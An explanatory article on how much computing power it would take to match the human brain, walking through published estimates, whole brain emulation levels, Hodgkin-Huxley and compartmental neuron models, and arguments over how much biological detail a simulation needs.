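# How much computing power it takes to match the human brain, and whether detailed biophysical simulation is needed

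## What it means to match the brain

Researchers have tried to estimate the computing power of the human brain since at least the 1950s. The mathematician John von Neumann, in work published posthumously in 1958, estimated that its nerve cells handle about 1e11 bits per second (1e11 is a one followed by eleven zeros). Later estimates have not converged. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collected published figures that range from about 1e12 to 1e43 operations per second. The low end is a hundredth of the capacity of a single V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020. The high end is more than 1e25 times the capacity of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion.

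Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain differ mostly because estimators disagree about how much biology a computer model has to include. Those at the low end count the signals that pass between brain cells and allow about one arithmetic operation for each, while those at the high end track every molecule.

People who forecast artificial intelligence use this number, and an uncertainty of thirty orders of magnitude would make it useless to them. The early forecasters Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil predicted when human-level AI would arrive partly by estimating when affordable hardware would match the brain. Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted a brain figure to help estimate how much computing power it would take to *train* such a system.

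### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in receiving and sending signals. It receives most signals through branching extensions called dendrites. A single long fibre called the axon carries outgoing signals away from the cell body and splits at its far end into many terminals. These terminals meet other cells, usually on their dendrites, at junctions called synapses, which have a very narrow gap.

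The signalling is partly electrical. Pumps in the neuron's outer membrane keep sodium, potassium and chloride ions at different concentrations inside and outside the cell, and the imbalance produces a voltage across the membrane, typically about −70 millivolts at rest. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins that let particular ions through when they open. If the voltage climbs to about −55 millivolts, one set of channels opens, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to the terminals, where it lets calcium in. The calcium can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap to the receiving cell and binds to receptors there. This opens channels that push the receiving cell's voltage up or down. Modellers often summarise the size of that push in one number, the synaptic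 weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and neuroscientists think these changes are one of the main ways the brain learns.

The textbook account leaves out the chemicals that neurons release into the surrounding tissue, which spread and affect whole groups of cells. It also leaves out gap junctions, channels through which some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours. Glia, the non-neuronal cells that are about as numerous as neurons, may do more than maintenance work. Researchers disagree about whether a model has to include any of this.

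The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, and the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. The 86 billion figure comes from a method that dissolves brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counts cell nuclei in samples of it. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argued that the published data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the original figure. The dispute hardly matters for an estimate of computing power, since the two ends of Goriely's range differ by a factor of 1.6. The number of synapses is a bigger source of uncertainty. Carlsmith puts it at 1e14 to 1e15, or very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, and many estimates of computing power scale directly with it.

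### What FLOP/s measures and what it leaves out

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Carlsmith assumes only that enough arithmetic, suitably arranged, could reproduce what the brain does, so using the unit does not imply that neurons do arithmetic.

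A computer also needs enough memory to hold its data and enough bandwidth to move it to the processors in time, and FLOP/s measures neither. Carlsmith assumes that both are always adequate, and he warns that his figures therefore don't show which actual machines could match the brain. Memory was a constraint for Eugene Izhikevich, who ran an early simulation on the scale of the human brain. He reported that storing all the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

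The same squeeze shows up on current hardware. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that a mouse brain with simplified neurons needs about 1e14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One high-end graphics processor can do the arithmetic, but it holds at most 288 gigabytes. They conclude that memory and the links between processors, more than raw speed, now limit simulations of mammalian brains. (Even the arithmetic is loose. In the web edition of the same work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the mouse figure is 5e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, at least fifty times higher, with the memory unchanged.)

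### Three goals

Matching the brain could mean any of three things, which may require different amounts of computing power.

The least demanding standard is equal task performance, which requires a machine to produce outputs as good as the brain's from the same inputs, by any internal method. Carlsmith's examples include taking at most an hour to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it, and at most a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*. The deadlines are essential because a very slow computer could otherwise meet the standard. Consciousness and personal identity matter only to the extent that they show up in inputs and outputs.

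A stricter goal is to perform the same tasks by brain-like means. Carlsmith does not think anyone has settled how similar to the brain the machine must be. The standard could require units that spike, realistic dendrites, or the right ion channels, and each choice would require a different amount of computing power. If the standard is loose enough, the goal becomes task performance alone again. He finds a similar problem with a variant that requires a system that some feasible training process or engineering effort could discover, because it raises further questions about what such processes can find.

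Emulation is the most demanding standard for matching the brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) took the term from computer science, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run another's software by reproducing its low-level functions. They define a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results, and an emulation as also mimicking its internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of description.

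Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter definition. Suppose a system with state x(t) and inputs I updates by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own update rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for brains. A circuit of only three neurons can be chaotic, and two copies of a chaotic system that start in slightly different states soon behave differently. But brains function despite noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. A good emulation would then behave as the original might have, without predicting each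 spike.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

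They also propose a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. In the web edition, the model must include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which through synapses), distinguish types of cell, represent each neuron at least as a single electrical unit, and run on the timescale of spikes. One edition defines "whole brain" as at least 90 percent of the neurons, and the other as 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. A model that meets the standard is a candidate emulation, and how faithful it is remains a separate, quantitative question.

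Neuroscientists use "simulation" for any run of a model's equations on a computer, including runs of highly detailed models built to get the internal dynamics right. A biophysical simulation in this sense may well be an attempt at emulation.

If a faithful emulation of a human brain ran in real time on some number of FLOP/s, that much computing power would be enough to match human task performance, since the emulation would perform the tasks. But proof that emulation takes 1e25 FLOP/s would not settle whether a machine could do a person's job on 1e15.

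### Enough, the minimum and the equivalent

Even with the goal fixed at task performance, "how much does it take?" could refer to an amount that is enough, the minimum amount, or an amount equivalent to what the brain uses. Carlsmith explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river and studies the only existing one to find out whether they have enough bricks. They count its bricks or, if it is steel, work out how many bricks would do what the steel does. If the answer is 100,000, they know that 100,000 bricks are enough. They still don't know the minimum, because the old bridge may be wasteful and nobody has worked out how efficient a bridge can be. And if the old bridge is steel, the number of bricks equivalent to it is unclear until somebody says what the comparison is for.

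Estimating the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's mechanisms can show, at best, that a certain amount is enough. Carlsmith claims only this for his own range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Such an estimate cannot rule out a more efficient design that needs far less. Paul Christiano, one of the technical advisors Carlsmith consulted, thought the gap might be small for some tasks, because he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks with close to maximal efficiency while using most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate that claim. If it is right, a brain-based figure is also some evidence about the minimum.

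One working system is enough to show that a given amount of computing power can match the brain. It is harder to show that this much is necessary, because that requires ruling out every design that uses less, including designs nobody has thought of.

### The cost of a level of detail

For a model that updates all its parts at regular intervals, the cost has a simple general form:

cost in FLOP/s = number of parts × operations per part per time step × time steps per second

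The computing power needed to run a brain model as fast as the brain is the number of parts in the model, times the operations per part at each update, times the number of updates per second. The parts are whatever the model represents individually, such as neurons, synapses, short stretches of membrane or molecules. The time step, which is the simulated time between updates, determines the number of updates per second. For example, a coarse model that lumps neurons into groups, with 1e13 connections between the groups, one operation per connection and 100 updates a second, needs 1e13 × 1 × 100 = 1e15 FLOP/s.

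The most common published estimates count an operation at a synapse only when a spike arrives there, so they multiply by the average firing rate instead of the number of time steps per second. Carlsmith gets 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s with one operation per spike arriving at a synapse, and 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s with one operation per synapse every millisecond.

A more detailed model has more parts. It usually needs more time steps too, because small things change quickly and the model has to update often enough to follow its fastest process. Spikes last about a millisecond, so a model of spiking neurons might take 1,000 steps per simulated second. The atoms in a molecule move appreciably within femtoseconds, so a model that follows them takes something like 1e15 steps per simulated second. Because the number of parts and the number of steps multiply, the computation required grows much faster than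 the number of parts.

Sandberg and Bostrom applied this arithmetic to a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one John Fiala presented at a workshop in 2007. The table lists the eight levels for which they estimated the computing power required, along with their separate memory estimates.

| Level | What the model tracks | Parts | FLOP per part per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
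|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 connections | 1 | 1e2 | 1e15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking network | individual neurons, spikes and synapses | 1e15 connections | 10 | 1e3 | 1e18 | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | voltages, ion channels and currents in pieces of neurons | 1e15 compartments | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | plus concentrations of small molecules | 1e18 | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e25 | 1e6 |
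| 7. Proteome | plus protein concentrations and gene expression | 1e19 | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e26 | 1e7 |
| 8. Protein complexes | plus the states of assembled proteins | 1e20 | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e27 | 1e8 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | plus their locations inside the cell | 1e21 | 1e3 | 1e6 | 1e30 | 1e9 |
| 10. Single molecules | positions of individual molecules | 1e25 | 1e3 | 1e15 | 1e43 | 3.1e14 |

The required compute rises by 28 orders of magnitude from the top row to the bottom. Shorter time steps account for 13 of these, a higher part count for 12, and more operations per part for 3. Memory rises by only about 13 orders because a model stores its state once, however often it updates it. The part count and update rate don't always rise together. Between the spiking network and electrophysiology, the part count stays at 1e15, and the extra compute comes from doing more arithmetic per part, ten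 times as often.

Sandberg and Bostrom put question marks against levels 1 and 2, where a model would represent whole mental functions or brain regions, and they gave no overall estimate of the computing power needed for level 11, quantum interactions. Levels 1 and 2 are hard to estimate because they require more understanding of the brain. A level 1 model might need very little computing power, but to build it one would have to know what each part of the brain computes. At more detailed levels, the modeller needs to know less about function and more about local rules, and the basic mechanics are well understood at the molecular level. Much of the appeal of detailed simulation is that it could produce a working brain before people understand how brains work, although it would need more FLOP/s.

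None of the entries is precise. Sandberg and Bostrom call their counts "quite debatable" and claim no more than order-of-magnitude accuracy. Carlsmith noticed that the figure for the spiking network does not follow from its own inputs, since 1e15 connections × 10 operations × 1,000 steps is 1e19, not 1e18. For electrophysiology, the original table lists 1,000 operations per *millisecond* per compartment, which comes to 1e21 over a full second. The printed 1e22 is correct only if each of the 10,000 time steps takes 1,000 operations. Every row from electrophysiology down also uses 1,000 operations per part, whether the part is a piece of membrane or a single molecule, so the number looks more like a placeholder than a measurement.

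The table was meant to show roughly when emulation might become affordable. At the assumed rates of hardware improvement, a tenfold error moved that date by only about five years, which was tolerable for this purpose. A single entry is not accurate enough to compare with a particular computer.

### Which level is enough

The choice of row depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system's large, slow behaviour does not depend on the details of the small, fast behaviour beneath it. Computers and lasers both have this property. An emulator of a computer, for example, can follow the bits and ignore the currents in the transistors. Turbulent fluids lack it, so a modeller who leaves out the small eddies gets the large ones wrong. If the brain's scales separate at the synapse, for instance, a simple rule for each synapse's effect can replace all the chemistry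 inside it, and the lower rows are irrelevant. If they separate nowhere, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible.

Small causes can have large effects in the brain. In a 2008 study by Houweling and Brecht, stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. This is evidence against models that average neurons together, but not against models that leave out molecules.

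The closest thing to an expert verdict is an informal poll at the workshop, held in Oxford in May 2007, on the resolution that whole brain emulation would need. The consensus was levels 4 to 6, which by the table's figures would take from 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s, a ten-million-fold range. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that elements from levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, though most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 or 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably needed to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers and protein changes contribute.

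Carlsmith remarks that strong selection effects probably influenced who attended. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, including the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord, so the group was not a representative sample of neuroscientists. A neuroscientist who believed that emulation requires simulating single molecules might have thought the project hopeless and not attended. Carlsmith suspects that selection also affected his own consultations with more than thirty experts, favouring people sympathetic to lower figures. The poll was also about emulation, so a participant who voted for level 5 was not claiming that a machine must simulate ion channels to do tasks such as writing software.

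Seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom's report, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as central and unresolved. Carlsmith found in his interviews that an expert's answer depends heavily on where they start. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for strong reasons to add anything, while others start with the biological complexity and ask for strong reasons to believe that a simplification keeps everything that matters. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody could record from all of a neuron's synapses at once in a living brain, so nobody knew exactly what inputs a model of that neuron had to handle. Such a recording might have changed minds in either group.

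## Estimating compute from ion channels and dendrites

Researchers who begin with the brain's biological complexity often estimate compute from its ion channels and dendrites. Ion channels determine when a neuron spikes, so an accurate model of them might reproduce the spikes even if the modeller doesn't know what the neuron contributes to behaviour. In a lecture that Carlsmith cites, the neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow took it as obvious that a whole brain simulated this way could do anything the brain can do. Shaul Druckmann, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, does not find it obvious that the models neuroscientists generally use at this level capture what a neuron does.

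Dendrites matter because they not only carry signals to the cell body but also have their own ion channels and can fire their own spikes. In 2017 Moore and colleagues reported that dendrites in living animals spiked five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep, and ten times as often during exploration. They suggested that these spikes might account for most of neural tissue's energy use. Energy is scarce in the brain, so Carlsmith thinks that dendritic spikes must be important for something if they use that much, but he finds their importance to task performance unclear.

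### Detail by default

Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, thinks nobody can yet place any limit on the biological detail that might matter to the brain's task performance. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019) summarizes his views and is not a transcript. He holds that many common simplifications lack solid scientific foundations and persist as "the way we do things," and he calls simplifying a mechanism before understanding it a dangerous game. Simple models can predict a neuron's spikes very accurately when an experimenter injects a noisy current into the cell body, but that experiment bypasses the dendrites.

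He also argues from evolution. If every protein, channel and cell type had a unique function, a single mutation could knock one out and make the whole system fail. Animals can evolve only because their parts have overlapping functions, so evolution tends to add complexity. Someone who looks for the one function of each part, as an engineer would, will misunderstand the brain.

Eve Marder, who studies the small circuit that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, told Open Philanthropy that she thinks smooth transitions, such as an animal gradually speeding up its walk, are central to understanding brains. A modeller who represents a neuron's eight kinds of ion channel with only three runs into what she called nasty bifurcations, points where the behaviour changes abruptly. One hypothesis is that neurons have so many overlapping channels because the overlap keeps the transitions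 smooth.

The evolutionary argument explains why the complexity exists, but a computer model may not need it. A program does not mutate, so it does not need redundancy that protects an animal from mutations. Two other experts whom Carlsmith consulted drew the opposite conclusion from evolutionary history. They reasoned that early neurons probably did something very simple, and that evolution is more likely to have recombined simple parts than to have made each one perform complex computation. Marder's point is harder to dismiss, because changing smoothly between modes is part of the task.

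Stephen Larson co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* (2020), he thinks that while nobody knows how much simplification is possible, the default should be the most conservative estimate of the computing power required, one that covers all the information processing in cell biology. He has tried, without success, to show that functional models can ignore the brain's temperature and the acidity of its cells. If OpenWorm reproduced the worm's behaviour across many conditions, its researchers would know that their model was detailed enough and could simplify it in a principled way.

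Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, worked from the same conviction on a much larger scale. In 2012, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop described Markram's intended simulation as a "grand unified theory of the brain".

### Doing neuroscience and betting on it

Much of this is sensible advice for neuroscientists, because a researcher who drops a mechanism too early may never find out what it did. But Carlsmith distinguishes how to do neuroscience from how to bet now on where it will lead, and a forecaster has to bet. Many claims that we can't rule out are probably false. Being unable to rule out high estimates is a reason to give them some probability, but not to treat them as the best guess.

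The worst-case rule also gives no reason to stop at ion channels. If nobody can limit how much detail matters, nobody can rule out the need to simulate single molecules at 1e43 FLOP/s, and a consistent worst-case budget would start at that figure. De Schutter thinks modellers can probably leave out the diffusion of individual neurotransmitter molecules, but he is then judging which details are likely to matter, as the simplifiers do.

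Larson would go further and decline to bet, because he thinks the evidence is too thin to conclude anything about FLOP/s. He compares it to a statistical result that misses the usual significance threshold. That standard is reasonable for publishing a finding, but people who have to plan for advanced AI will act on some figure whether or not they state it. Carlsmith explicitly estimates that there is less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain's task performance requires more than 1e21 FLOP/s.

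Sceptics of simplification rightly point out that failing to find something is weak evidence against it when the instruments could not have detected it. De Schutter notes that experimenters can activate individual synapses in a dish with a laser, but only excitatory ones, and only one after another because the beam has to move. Researchers also keep finding new phenomena. In 2020 Gidon and colleagues described a previously unreported kind of calcium-driven spike in the dendrites of human cortical neurons. So the lack of proof that a task needs this detail should lower compute estimates only modestly.

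### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

To price the detail, one needs the equations. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical account of the spike in the giant axon of the squid, and biophysical models still build on it. For a patch of membrane with voltage V, the main equation is:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

The left side is the membrane's capacitance C times the rate at which the voltage changes. Capacitance measures how much charge it takes to change the voltage. On the right, I is current that enters from elsewhere, such as a synapse or an electrode. The other three terms are currents through the membrane's sodium channels, its potassium channels, and "leak" channels that stay open.

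Each membrane current is a conductance times a driving force. The conductance measures how easily ions pass through the membrane, and g_Na and g_K are the sodium and potassium conductances when all channels of that type are open. The driving force is the difference between V and the voltage at which the net flow of that ion would stop, which is E_Na for sodium and E_K for potassium.

The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. A sodium channel behaves as if it had three activation gates, each open with probability m, and one inactivation gate, open with probability h. All four must be open for sodium to pass, which gives m³h. A potassium channel behaves as if it had four identical gates, which gives n⁴. Each variable follows an equation of the same form:

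dm/dt = α_m(V)(1 − m) − β_m(V) m

Here α_m is the rate at which closed gates open and β_m is the rate at which open gates close. Both depend on the voltage through exponential functions that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to their measurements. The model has four equations per patch, one for the voltage and three for the gates. A spike happens because the m gates react fastest. They let sodium in, which raises the voltage and opens more m gates. Then the slower h gates close, the n gates open, and the voltage comes back down.

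A computer follows the equations in small steps. Take the standard squid values, with a resting voltage of −65 millivolts (mV), and suppose that a sudden input has pushed V to −50 mV before any gate has moved. The gates still have their resting values of m = 0.053, h = 0.596 and n = 0.318. For a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the program does the following:

1. It computes the currents, in microamperes per square centimetre, with outward flow positive. Sodium gives 120 × 0.053³ × 0.596 × (−50 − 50), or about −1.1. Potassium gives 36 × 0.318⁴ × (−50 + 77), or about 9.9. The leak gives 0.3 × (−50 + 54.4), or about 1.3.
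2. It adds them to get a net outward current of about 10.2. With a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, the voltage falls at 10.2 mV per millisecond, so it drops by 1.0 mV in this step, to −51.0 mV.
3. It evaluates the opening and closing rates at −50 mV and moves the gates. m rises to 0.099, h falls to 0.587 and n rises to 0.323.
4. It starts again from the new values.

The voltage has gone down, but m has nearly doubled. Because the sodium conductance depends on the cube of m, it has risen more than sixfold. By the third step the sodium current outweighs the other two, and the voltage begins to climb into a spike.

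Eugene Izhikevich counted 120 floating point operations for each 0.1-millisecond step. Half of these come from the exponentials in the six rate functions, one in each, which he counted as ten operations apiece. At 10,000 steps per second, this is 1.2e6 FLOP/s per patch, so 1e11 neurons with one patch each would need 1.2e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith, who did not verify Izhikevich's count, rounds this to 1e17. He uses it as his high-end estimate for the processes that determine when neurons fire, and suspects it is more than the brain's tasks require. Marder cautioned him that the compute actually needed depends heavily on the platform, the programming language and the method of integration.

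Some estimators count the operations for the same equations much less often. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar appears to count 1,200 operations, enough to run the model for one millisecond, only when a neuron spikes. At average rates of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, that would cut the total to between 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s. But a program running a Hodgkin-Huxley model determines whether the cell spikes by solving the equations at every time step, including those between spikes. To skip those steps, a modeller needs a rule that predicts the next spike with less computation, and that rule amounts to a different neuron model.

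### Dividing a neuron into compartments

A single patch has one voltage, but a real neuron's voltage varies from place to place. The cable equation describes how it spreads along a dendrite:

C ∂V/∂t = (d / 4R) ∂²V/∂x² − I_ion + I_syn

Here x is the distance along the dendrite, d is its diameter, and R is the electrical resistivity of the fluid inside. I_ion is the sum of the channel currents, which can have the Hodgkin-Huxley form, and I_syn is the current from synapses. The second-derivative term measures how far the voltage at a point lies below the average of the voltages on either side. When the voltage is below that average, current flows in from the neighbouring stretches and raises it.

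Since a program cannot store the voltage at every point, the modeller cuts the dendrite into compartments, short pieces that each have a single voltage. For compartment number j, with length Δx, the equation becomes:

C dV_j/dt = (d / 4RΔx²)(V_{j−1} − 2V_j + V_{j+1}) − I_ion,j + I_syn,j

Where the dendrite branches, a compartment has three neighbours and the bracket gains another term. Every compartment also has its own gating variables, so a neuron with 1,000 compartments is in effect 1,000 Hodgkin-Huxley patches joined by resistors.

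Each compartment has to be short enough that the voltage barely changes within it. De Schutter told Open Philanthropy that compartments in older models were typically tens of microns long, which he considers adequate for voltage but not for molecular events. A large cortical neuron has something like a centimetre of dendrite in total, so dividing it at this length gives hundreds of compartments, up to about a thousand. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) reports that automated reconstructions from microscope scans can produce thousands, but that modellers can usually merge many of these while keeping the cell's responses roughly the same. The error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and the field has no established rule for how many are enough.

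The division into compartments also limits the time step. The simplest method computes each compartment's new voltage from its neighbours' old ones. If the step is too long, the method overcorrects, so a voltage slightly above its neighbours' ends up further below them, then further above, and the error grows until the results are meaningless. Ignoring channel currents, the method is stable only for steps shorter than 2RCΔx²/d. For a dendrite 1 micron thick in compartments of 20 microns, with typical values of R and C, the limit is about 0.008 milliseconds. Halving the compartment length cuts the limit to a quarter and doubles the number of compartments, so the work increases eightfold.

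Simulators usually avoid this limit with an implicit method, which solves for all the new voltages together so that each is consistent with its neighbours' new values. Because a dendritic tree has no loops, the extra arithmetic grows only in proportion to the number of compartments. The need for accuracy then limits the time step. Near the peak of a Hodgkin-Huxley spike, the m gates settle in about 0.1 milliseconds, and steps of a full millisecond would skip the whole upstroke. A common time step is 0.025 milliseconds, or 40,000 steps per second of simulated time.

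Linssen and Koene observe that modellers often choose the time step by rule of thumb, and that halving it typically doubles the computation. Simulating a network can require smaller steps than simulating a single cell. Hansel and colleagues found in 1998 that standard integration methods need very small steps to reproduce how large networks synchronise, even when the model neurons are far simpler than Hodgkin and Huxley's. Carlsmith gives 0.001 milliseconds as an example.

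### What the compartments cost

In a compartmental model, the parts in the general formula for compute are the compartments of all the neurons. The table shows how the total compute for 1e11 neurons rises with each addition.

| Model | Compartments per neuron | Operations per compartment per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1 | 120 | 1e4 | 1.2e6 | 1.2e17 |
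| Hodgkin-Huxley, branching cell | 1,000 | 120 | 1e4 | 1.2e9 | 1.2e20 |
| With about twenty channel types | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e10 | 1e21 |
| With steps of 0.01 milliseconds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1e5 | 1e11 | 1e22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiology level | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e11 | 1e22 |

Dendrites account for most of the increase. Modeling every neuron's branching shape multiplies the compute by 1,000, while the extra channels and finer time steps together multiply it by about 80. The figure for twenty channel types assumes one or two gating variables per type and 30 operations per variable. The 30 comes from dividing Izhikevich's 120 operations among his four equations. Twenty types may be too few, since Druckmann told Carlsmith that a neuron can have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types.

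Sandberg and Bostrom also estimate 1e22, but they assume ten times as many compartments and a coarser time step. Their figure of 1,000 operations per compartment is reasonable for a cell with about twenty channel types, although it looked like a placeholder.

All these figures cover only firing. The equations above keep synaptic weights and channel densities fixed, so a model that also learned would need more compute.

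### The Hay model

In 2011 Etay Hay and colleagues, including Markram, published a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron whose dendrites reach from deep in the cortex almost to its surface. They built it to reproduce the ordinary spikes near the cell body and the calcium spikes in the upper dendrites. It has become a standard example of a biophysically detailed neuron model.

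Carlsmith estimates that a brain made of such neurons would need 1e24 FLOP/s, but he marks the figure with a question mark and calls it very loose. He based it on an artificial neural network that David Beniaguev and colleagues had trained to imitate the Hay model, rather than counting the Hay model's own operations. The network needs about 1e7 operations per simulated millisecond, and they had reported that it ran about 2,000 times faster than the Hay model. Carlsmith multiplied the network's operations by roughly 1,000, to get 1e10 per millisecond, or 1e13 FLOP/s per neuron.

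Counting a neuron model's differential equations directly requires some assumptions. The imitating network took 1,278 synaptic inputs, which would fit a cell of about 640 compartments with one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each. If each compartment has ten channel types with 15 gating variables in total, plus a voltage and a calcium concentration, it needs 17 equations, and the whole cell needs about 11,000. Beniaguev and colleagues put the number in the thousands, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes. The estimate of 11,000 may be somewhat high, since real dendrites do not have every channel type everywhere.

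At 30 operations per equation, each compartment takes about 510 operations per step. With steps of 0.025 milliseconds, the cost per neuron is:

640 compartments × 510 operations × 40,000 steps per second ≈ 1.3e10 FLOP/s

For 1e11 neurons, this comes to 1.3e21 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure. Giving each cell 10,000 synapses, at ten operations per synapse per step, would add roughly another third. Looking up the exponentials in a table would save much of the computation. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, but it is very unlikely to be off by a factor of a thousand. To reach 1e13 FLOP/s per neuron with the same compartments and time step, the program would have to perform about 390,000 operations per compartment per step, which is over 3,000 times what Izhikevich counted for a Hodgkin-Huxley patch and far more than the equations require.

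The gap most likely comes from treating run time as a measure of arithmetic. Neural networks spend most of their time on large matrix multiplications, which processors perform at close to full speed. A compartmental simulator does many small calculations that depend on one another, and its processor may spend much of the time idle until data arrives. If the network also ran on a graphics processor and the simulator on an ordinary one, part of the ratio reflects the difference between the chips. When the operations are counted directly, the imitating network does about 2e10 FLOP/s per cell, slightly more than the model it replaces, even though it runs far faster.

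Even 1.3e21 FLOP/s is probably too high for a whole brain at this level of detail, because it assumes every neuron has dendrites like those of one of the largest cells in the cortex. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are cortical. Most of the others are cerebellar granule cells, which are tiny and have only a few short dendrites. If only the cortical neurons needed the full amount of compute per neuron, the total would be about 2e20 FLOP/s. However, the model describes a rat neuron, and human neurons are larger.

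### Markram's exaflop

Markram's own figure is far lower than any of these. Carlsmith reports that Waldrop's 2012 article put the computing power for Markram's very detailed simulation of the human brain at roughly 1e18 operations per second (one exaflop). That is 1e7 operations per second for each of 1e11 neurons, which is enough to simulate about eight Hodgkin-Huxley compartments at steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or less than a thousandth of a neuron like Hay's on the direct count.

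The 1e18 FLOP/s figure could be consistent with a very detailed model if the simulation runs slower than real time. By the direct count, simulating a brain made of Hay neurons in real time takes 1.3e21 FLOP/s, so an exaflop machine working at full efficiency would need about 22 minutes to simulate one second. That might be fast enough for studying a few seconds of brain activity, but a system that slow could not match a person's task performance. Markram may instead have meant a real-time simulation with only a handful of compartments per neuron, or one with full detail in a small part of the brain and simpler neurons elsewhere.

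Markram may instead have counted synapses. He has used a figure of 1e15 synapses for the brain, and one operation per synapse per millisecond comes to exactly 1e18 FLOP/s. But that would leave no compute for ion channels. In a 2018 video, he gave about 4e29 FLOP/s for a molecular simulation of the human brain and specified that it would run in real time. The 2012 figure, as Carlsmith cites it, does not specify real time. At the level of detail of Markram's published neuron model, it is at least hundreds of times too low for a real-time simulation.

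## Testing whether a simpler neuron model is enough

A simulation that solves for the voltage in every dendrite of every neuron needs roughly 1e21 FLOP/s. Most of that is unnecessary if a much simpler model turns the same inputs into the same spikes, and researchers can check this one neuron at a time. They send many patterns of input into a living neuron, or into a detailed biophysical model of one, and record its voltage and spikes. They fit a simpler model to most of the recordings, then measure how well it predicts the rest. They hold some back because a model with enough parameters can match the recordings it was fitted to without capturing the rule behind them.

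### How accurate the predictions have to be

Neuroscientists haven't agreed on how closely a simpler model must match a real neuron's spikes. One modeller might require only the right number of spikes in each tenth of a second, while another might require every spike at the right millisecond, and they still dispute which matters to the brain. Barn owls need very precise spike times to work out where a sound comes from. But when Izhikevich and Edelman altered a single spike among millions in a large simulated network, the whole pattern of firing changed within half a second. Since real brains function despite noise, they probably don't depend on the exact pattern. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts, but not all.

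A neuron does not respond identically each time it receives the same current, which limits how well any model can predict its spikes. In 2014, Naud and colleagues injected noisy currents into the cell body and upper dendrite of layer 5 pyramidal cells in a dish, and predicted the spikes with a model of only two compartments. The predicted and real spikes coincided at a rate of 50 percent, which rose to 72 percent after dividing by the cells' own reliability. That correction is fair in a dish, where little else acts on the cell. In a living brain, some of the apparent noise may be the neuron's response to inputs that the experimenter did not record, and a model that ignores it may leave out something the task requires.

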